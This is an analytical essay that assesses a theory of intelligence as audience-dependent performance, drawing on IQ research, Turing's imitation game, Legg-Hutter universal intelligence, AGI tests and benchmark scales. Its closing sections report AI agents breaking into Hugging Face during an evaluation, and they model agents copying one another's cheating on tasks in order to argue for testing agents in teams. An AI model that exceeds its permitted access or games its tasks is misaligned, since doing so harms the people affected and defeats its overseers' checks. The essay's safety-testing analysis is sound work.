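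The mutualism model shows that *g* needn't be a thing in the head, but it doesn't rule that out. Test results from a single occasion often can't distinguish between the two explanations. Following children over several years is more informative, because mutualism implies that those with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore offer some support for Attard-Frost's suspicion of "general intelligence", but very little for her attack on individualism. In their model, the processes that help one another belong to the same person, and they attribute the limits on those processes mainly to biology.

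### Testing people without their tools

Attard-Frost uses disability to argue directly against individualism. She objects to attributing a disability to a person's innate weakness when society has failed to provide support. Besides phone reminders, her examples of support include software that sharpens the senses and interpreters who help with a task. A test that removes all such support is therefore not "an accurate reproduction" of how people think in ordinary life.

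This is true, and it matters a good deal when an institution uses an unaided score to decide what someone can do with help. But a test can tell us about ordinary life without reproducing it. Unaided scores correlate with how people do at school and work, where they have had books, colleagues and, more recently, phones. An unaided test can also show that somebody needs support. Van Hoogdalem and Bosman argued in 2024 that psychologists should stop using intelligence tests on individuals. In *On the usefulness of testing intelligence*, Hemker, Timmerman and colleagues concede some of the pair's concerns about measurement error and context, but consider complete dismissal of the tests too absolute.

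Researchers could take the argument further by testing the same people with and without their usual tools and seeing which result better predicts how they manage at work. If the tools raised everyone's score equally, the ranking would stay the same, but if they mostly helped low scorers, the unaided ranking would mislead employers. Attard-Frost doesn't cite any such comparison. However, her complaint that the field is stuck has support from inside it. Kato, Cheban-Gore and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Ability Testing in the Workplace*, write that how people conceptualise and measure cognitive abilities at work has changed very little in a century.

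Attard-Frost cites the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom (2019), whose criticism of Carroll's model she takes to demonstrate that the dominant tests remain committed to individualism. Their main target is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which merges Carroll's model with one developed by Raymond Cattell and John Horn and now guides the design of many IQ tests. Horn rejected the general factor and Carroll defended it. Canivez and Youngstrom are closer to Carroll. They argue that the scores for broad abilities often add little to the overall score, and that psychologists should give the general factor more weight. Under their reforms, people would still be tested individually, and the result would be closer to a single number. Attard-Frost could fairly cite Canivez and Youngstrom as examples of individualism, but not as critics of it.

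### Who does what in the Imitation Game

The game in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place.

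Attard-Frost gives the computer the interrogator's job in Turing's game. She writes that it must imitate human intelligence "by differentiating the man from the woman", while the man and the woman try to convince it of their manhood and womanhood. She quotes a line about shingled hair, with the longest strands nine inches long, as an example of the messages it must interpret. In Turing's paper, this is a sample answer from the man, who is pretending to be a woman. Both players are trying to pass as the woman, so neither is performing masculinity.

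The mistake invalidates the observation she calls "especially notable", that Turing set the computer a task of telling genders apart. Her broader claim still holds, that Turing's view resembles her own because he looks for intelligence in socially embedded actions and not in the machinery. In the real game, the machine is the performer, the interrogator is the audience, and the rate of wrong identifications is the measurement. The interrogator's expectations about women also affect the result. The real game therefore illustrates value-dependent cognitive performance better than the one she describes. Earlier queer readers of Turing had already emphasized the man's imitation of a woman.

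Gender may matter less to the game than any of these readings suggest. When Turing restates the question later in the paper, a man plays the other part, and the machine seems to need only to pass as human. Turing also calls the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaces it with the game, which he doesn't offer as a definition of intelligence. He would probably have resisted Attard-Frost's label, "Turing's ontology of AI", for that reason.

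### Must machines be like people?

Attard-Frost says the game's premise is anthropocentric, since it assumes that human behaviour is intrinsically worth imitating. Turing raises a version of this objection himself when he asks whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He calls the objection very strong, but replies that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. A machine that fails the game might therefore still think, though success would be enough to show that it does.

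Attard-Frost also connects anthropocentrism in AI with the religious idea of man as the height of creation. Turing writes that he is "unable to accept any part of" the theological objection that only humans have souls, and that he would find it more convincing if it put animals in the same class as people. He also suggests that those who like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation need consolation more than refutation.

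The charge does hold against the game as a measuring instrument. Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a person naturally would, and he expects it to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid detection. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error. If a machine can lose the game by adding correctly, then human performance is the standard, whatever Turing thought of human superiority.

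### Strawberries and cream

The charge of utilitarianism depends on Turing's word "idiotic". Attard-Frost reports that he thought a machine could perhaps enjoy a dessert but called any attempt to build one idiotic. She concludes that he saw no economic use in it and expected intelligent machines to be useful. By that reasoning, she says, people who indulge in such pleasures are idiotic too, unless someone can make money out of it.

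Enjoying strawberries and cream is on Turing's list of things that sceptics say no machine will ever do, along with being kind and falling in love. He grants that readers may find the example frivolous. He calls the attempt to make a machine enjoy the dish idiotic, but gives no reason, economic or otherwise. He applies the word to the engineering project, not to the pleasure, and he calls the dish "delicious". The essay's conclusion about people doesn't follow, because people can enjoy strawberries without anyone having to build the capacity into them.

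Turing may also have been joking. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, quotes the logician Robin Gandy's memory of Turing reading parts of the paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy doesn't say which parts, so this only hints at the paper's tone.

Turing explains in his next sentence that the example matters because it is harder for a machine that can't enjoy strawberries and cream to be friends with people in the way that they are friends with one another. He is interested in how shared pleasures contribute to a relationship, which is close to Attard-Frost's concerns. He illustrates human friendship with friendliness "between white man and white man, or between black man and black man", evidently taking it for granted that friendship within a race was the natural comparison. A critic looking for the social values in the paper could have made much more of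 that sentence than of the strawberries and cream example.

Her related claim that Turing favoured reasoning over sensing and experiencing has better evidence. He designed the game to draw a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and the interrogator can't see, hear or touch the players. But the questions include a request for a sonnet, which isn't an obvious example of economic usefulness. At the end of the paper, he suggests giving a machine the best available sense organs and teaching it English, as one might teach a child.

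### The questions left open

Two questions from Attard-Frost's table have already come up as examples of her method. Here are the rest, in shortened form.

| Dimension | Individual human intelligence | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Why treat cognition as separable from social action and technology? | Why treat AI's cognition as situated in technology but not in society? |
| Normative | What do dominant politics, economics and cultures expect of individuals, and how does this shape their thinking? | Which human traits would be undesirable in machines? Why treat machine cognition as a utility, and what other relations with AI are possible? |
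| Performative | Why do testers usually rely on individualist values, and what could replace them? | How might measures such as accuracy, speed and efficiency reproduce harmful norms, and what could replace them? |

Some of these are good research questions. The first could lead to an experiment comparing people with and without their tools, and the question about undesirable human traits applies well to a machine that makes arithmetic mistakes on purpose. The question about AI and society fits Attard-Frost's material less well, because Turing's machine has to converse with a person, and she praises him for locating intelligence in socially embedded actions.

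Attard-Frost acknowledges that "the small selection of domains and texts" limits her analysis. She chose the two texts to represent their domains, but neither can do so alone. Horn worked on the same kind of data as Carroll and rejected the general factor. The mutualism model was also 16 years old when Attard-Frost was finishing the chapter. Turing proposed a game that no computer of his day could play well, so his paper is weak evidence about the values of the people who build and test AI systems now.

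## What does the theory imply for artificial general intelligence and AI risk?

Attard-Frost's chapter in Klipphahn-Karge and colleagues does not make a full argument about AGI. It mentions superintelligence only in a list of possible domains, alongside general intelligence, plant intelligence and threat intelligence. Elsewhere, she discusses general intelligence only as part of Carroll's model of human abilities. General intelligence fits her definition of a domain badly, because a domain groups similar activities and people call a system general when it can handle dissimilar ones. She could treat general intelligence as a collection of domains, but then somebody would have to decide which domains to include and how much weight to give each one.

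The chapter comes closest to AI risk when it cites two critics of current development. Asp describes the people building dangerous AI systems as often "compulsively and irrationally driven" by market forces. Crogan, writing about military AI, uses "emergent stupidity" for cases where people automate decisions so thoroughly that the process becomes too fast and complex for them to control. Attard-Frost draws on both to question whether human intelligence is a good model for machines. But Crogan also worries about losing control, and that worry only makes sense if the machines are good at what they do.

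### What Attard-Frost has said since

She was more direct in a February 2024 interview with Tech Policy Press, which covered her essay "AI Countergovernance" and another essay, in *Heliotrope*, about priests conjuring something they can't control. She said that AGI and superintelligence had once been purely science fiction, but groups such as OpenAI were now telling people to take them seriously as policy issues. In her view, these ideas get their force from long-standing cultural stories about huge promises and perils. Those stories let proponents speculate, in some cases without much evidence, and the result feels like "a faith-based assertion" about what the technology might do.

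People already struggle to explain what AI systems do, to keep control of them and to avoid trusting them too much. Attard-Frost sees the superintelligence scenarios as the same problems on a larger scale. She would therefore base policy on present evidence and try to solve the problems now, which she says would "presumably" lead to better outcomes later.

That "presumably" needs more support than she gives it. A manager can control an automated system by checking its decisions by hand when it makes ten a day, but not when it makes ten thousand. Present evidence also includes trends, and it has changed a good deal since 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, independently investigated the incident. The agents were not superintelligent, but by Attard-Frost's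 own standard, policymakers now have evidence for taking loss of control seriously.

She was also clearer in the interview than in the chapter about what definitions do in practice. Governments often admit that nobody is sure what AI is, then adopt a definition for one policy. The definition brings some issues into scope and leaves the rest as externalities. A definition that covers data, algorithms and models, for example, can leave out the lithium mines, undersea cables and human labour that AI systems depend on. This point holds whether or not intelligence is a performance.

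### Can anyone measure generality without choosing values?

The most ambitious attempt is the formula behind Legg and Hutter's verbal definition. Legg and Hutter give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one 10-bit environment counts as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits. Legg and Hutter choose these weights because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations to complicated ones. A chess computer scores very low, since chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

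Like Attard-Frost after them, Legg and Hutter write that the result of an IQ test depends on which problems it includes and how it weights them, and that these choices reflect culture and values. They hoped to avoid this by basing their measure on computation, and they describe it as objective and "in no way anthropocentric". But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and they concede that changing this reference machine can change how agents compare.

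In a made-up case with only two environments, agent P has an expected reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent Q has 0.3 and 0.8. On one machine, the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 6, so P scores about 0.116 and Q scores 0.050. On another machine the lengths are reversed, so Q leads with about 0.105 to P's 0.039, even though neither agent has changed.

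Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effects can be arbitrarily large if the choice of machine is unrestricted. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it was designed for. They construct an environment that always gives no reward after AIXI's first action and always gives the maximum reward after any other first action. They then choose a machine whose weighting gives this environment 99% of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also show that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

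This supports Attard-Frost's claim that measuring intelligence requires a prior choice, even under a definition designed to avoid one. It gives less support to her claim that the choice expresses an audience's values. "Subjective" here means relative to a machine, and nobody chooses a universal Turing machine because they support capitalism. Leike and Hutter also call the machines in their proofs unnatural. A principled way to pick a natural machine would remove much of the problem, but they report that the best-known attempt to find one failed. Requiring the machine to be simple doesn't help much either, because simplicity has to be measured relative to some other machine.

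The preference for simple environments is easier to recognise as a value. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Someone who needs a system for complicated situations could reasonably want different weights.

### An AGI test built on IQ theory

Attard-Frost's criticisms of Carroll became more relevant to AI in October 2025, when Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the successor to Carroll's model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers had mostly debated general intelligence without reference to research on human intelligence, but this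 test is a clear exception.

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it scores 100% on a test of ten abilities, each worth 10% and divided into narrower ones. The 10% for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of 4% for induction, 2% each for deduction and for understanding other minds, and 1% each for planning and adaptation. One question is whether a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. The test specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can grade a system by hand and use the best material available at the time.

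| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

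Both models are now well behind the frontier, so their scores are more useful for understanding the test than for judging current AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) praises the test for specifying whom it compares machines with and for drawing on a century of experience in test construction. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system must act on its own initiative or can wait for prompts.

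Attard-Frost's chapter predates the test, so applying her charges to it requires inference. Her complaint about testing people without their tools applies surprisingly well. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness, such as searching external documents because its own recall is unreliable. They don't want evaluators to mistake this for real breadth. But a customer who needs a correct answer may not care whether the system remembered it or looked it up, just as an employer may not care that a punctual employee relies on phone reminders. Hendrycks and colleagues object on practical grounds that these workarounds are inefficient and break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, testers could show it by giving systems their usual tools and setting them longer tasks.

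The charge of overgeneralising is weaker, because the paper acknowledges most of the limitations behind it. Its examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, it leaves out physical skills, and it describes equal weights as one of many possible choices. It also warns that a system scoring 90% could still have no long-term memory, and recommends reporting all ten results. The charge of anthropocentrism holds, since the paper deliberately uses an educated human adult as its standard. Legg and Hutter had already objected to using human tests on machines, partly because a machine might consist only of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions.

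Attard-Frost's charge of capitalist individualism mostly fails, because Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly separate AGI from economic value. They reason that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. The charge would better fit the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, which defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

How close GPT-5 comes to AGI depends heavily on how an audience weights the ten abilities. An audience that cared only about knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would give GPT-5 97% and GPT-4 60%. An audience that cared only about the three kinds of memory would give them 27% and 20%. But GPT-5 scores at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no weighting puts GPT-4 ahead. Value dependency has the same limit in the chatbot example, where one bot came last for anyone who valued only closures and solutions.

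### Should AGI be a goal?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that their field should stop aiming for AGI and describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The trap closest to Attard-Frost's argument is presuming value-neutrality, or treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political, social or ethical choices. The paper gives Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example, and Leike and Hutter's result makes this criticism more convincing.

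Another trap is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings researchers have given to generality, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts and its success on data it was not trained on. Each could justify a different research programme. They recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and giving affected communities and other disciplines a larger role in choosing them.

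They concede that better definitions might avoid the traps. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term has become too loaded for careful definition to fix. This is a reasonable argument about research priorities, but a less persuasive one against measuring AGI, because people also measure things they hope to prevent. A government could use the test by Hendrycks and colleagues as a warning system without wanting any company to reach 100%.

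### A common scale for AI models

If intelligence depended entirely on the audience, results from tests designed by different people for different purposes might not fit together. In fact they fit together quite well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI). They assumed that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

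score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. The capability numbers also predicted how long a task each model could complete, with a fit of 85%, even though the researchers hadn't used that data to calculate them. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Attard-Frost's theory and with Barack and Jaegle's claim that no common scale ranks different intelligences.

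She still has two good replies. First, a single number can summarise the scores without corresponding to any single thing inside the models, and the same may be true of the general factor in people. Second, benchmark designers are a fairly uniform audience. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only part of economically useful work. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Even within the collection, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse on one involving images, so a programmer and a photo editor could reasonably rank the same models differently.

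A different objection concerns the size of the gaps between models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. For example, Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year on their scale. By their own conversion, that gain multiplies the length of task a model can complete by about 7.6. The same progress is therefore linear on their scale but exponential in task length. Attard-Frost could say that choosing a scale means deciding what matters, but that decision would not change which tasks the models completed.

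### Does the theory weaken the case for AI risk?

Attard-Frost's theory weakens some arguments about artificial general intelligence and AI risk. An argument that treats intelligence as one quantity, and assumes that a system with more of it will be better at everything, needs evidence that abilities rise together. The theory is a good reason to ask for that evidence, and to ask in which settings researchers collected it.

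But most of the case for risk can be made without the word "intelligence". It rests on the claims that AI systems can reliably bring about outcomes over long stretches of work, that people may not want those outcomes, and that the systems may be difficult to stop. If an AI agent copies a hospital's patient records and sends them to a criminal, the criminal has the records whether or not the audience calls the agent intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly define "pandemic AI" by its ability to engineer and produce a dangerous pathogen, and "cyberwarfare AI" by its ability to carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure, and they note that either could arrive before AGI.

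Researchers can measure some of this directly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours has a two-hour horizon. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's results suggest that horizons may have started doubling every four months in 2024, instead of every seven. In November 2026, METR reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

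This measure also depends on values. METR chose to use mostly software tasks, set the success rate at 50%, and measure each task by how long it takes skilled humans. A hospital choosing a system to prescribe drugs would want a much higher success rate, which would give a much shorter time horizon. Time horizons also don't show what a system will try to do, so they support only the first part of the argument for risk. Still, if a model finishes a day's programming without help, it has done so whoever the audience is, and someone could misuse that ability without any further theory of intelligence.

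Deciding which outcomes count as harm requires values, so Attard-Frost's questions about who gets to choose are useful here. People disagree about whether replacing illustrators with image generators is a harm or a saving, but much less about whether a pandemic is a harm. Value dependency therefore makes the least difference for the worst risks.

### When testing one agent at a time is misleading

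The relational part of the theory has a more constructive use in AI safety. Attard-Frost objects to measuring an agent "in contrived isolation from other agencies". She was writing about human intelligence tests, so applying her objection to safety tests is an inference, though a natural one when agents work in groups. METR examined how the agents collaborated, as well as how they behaved and reasoned, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

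Testing agents one at a time could miss cheating that spreads within a team. Suppose a company runs ten copies of an agent as a team. A copy working alone cheats on 1% of its tasks, but a copy that has seen a teammate cheat does so on half of its tasks. If the copies act independently until one cheats, the chance that at least one has cheated is about 10% after each has done one task, and about 87% after each has done 20. Once one copy has cheated, the habit can spread to the others.

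A tester who examined the copies individually would report a cheating rate of 1%, which is accurate for agents working alone but badly wrong for the same agents in a team. Barack and Jaegle's version of the relational view describes this well, since the disposition to cheat belongs to the agent and its context together. Attard-Frost's version adds the audience. To test whether that addition is needed, researchers could show some agents a grader accepting a teammate's cheat and show others the grader rejecting the same cheat. If the audience's judgement matters, the second group should cheat less. If both groups cheat equally often, Barack and Jaegle's simpler version is enough.

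Developers could therefore test agents in the kinds of groups they plan to deploy, with some members already cheating, and report the results separately from single-agent results. Attard-Frost's point about definitions also applies here. If a law defines an AI system as a single model and requires its developer to test only that model, the tests could miss a failure that appears when several copies work together.
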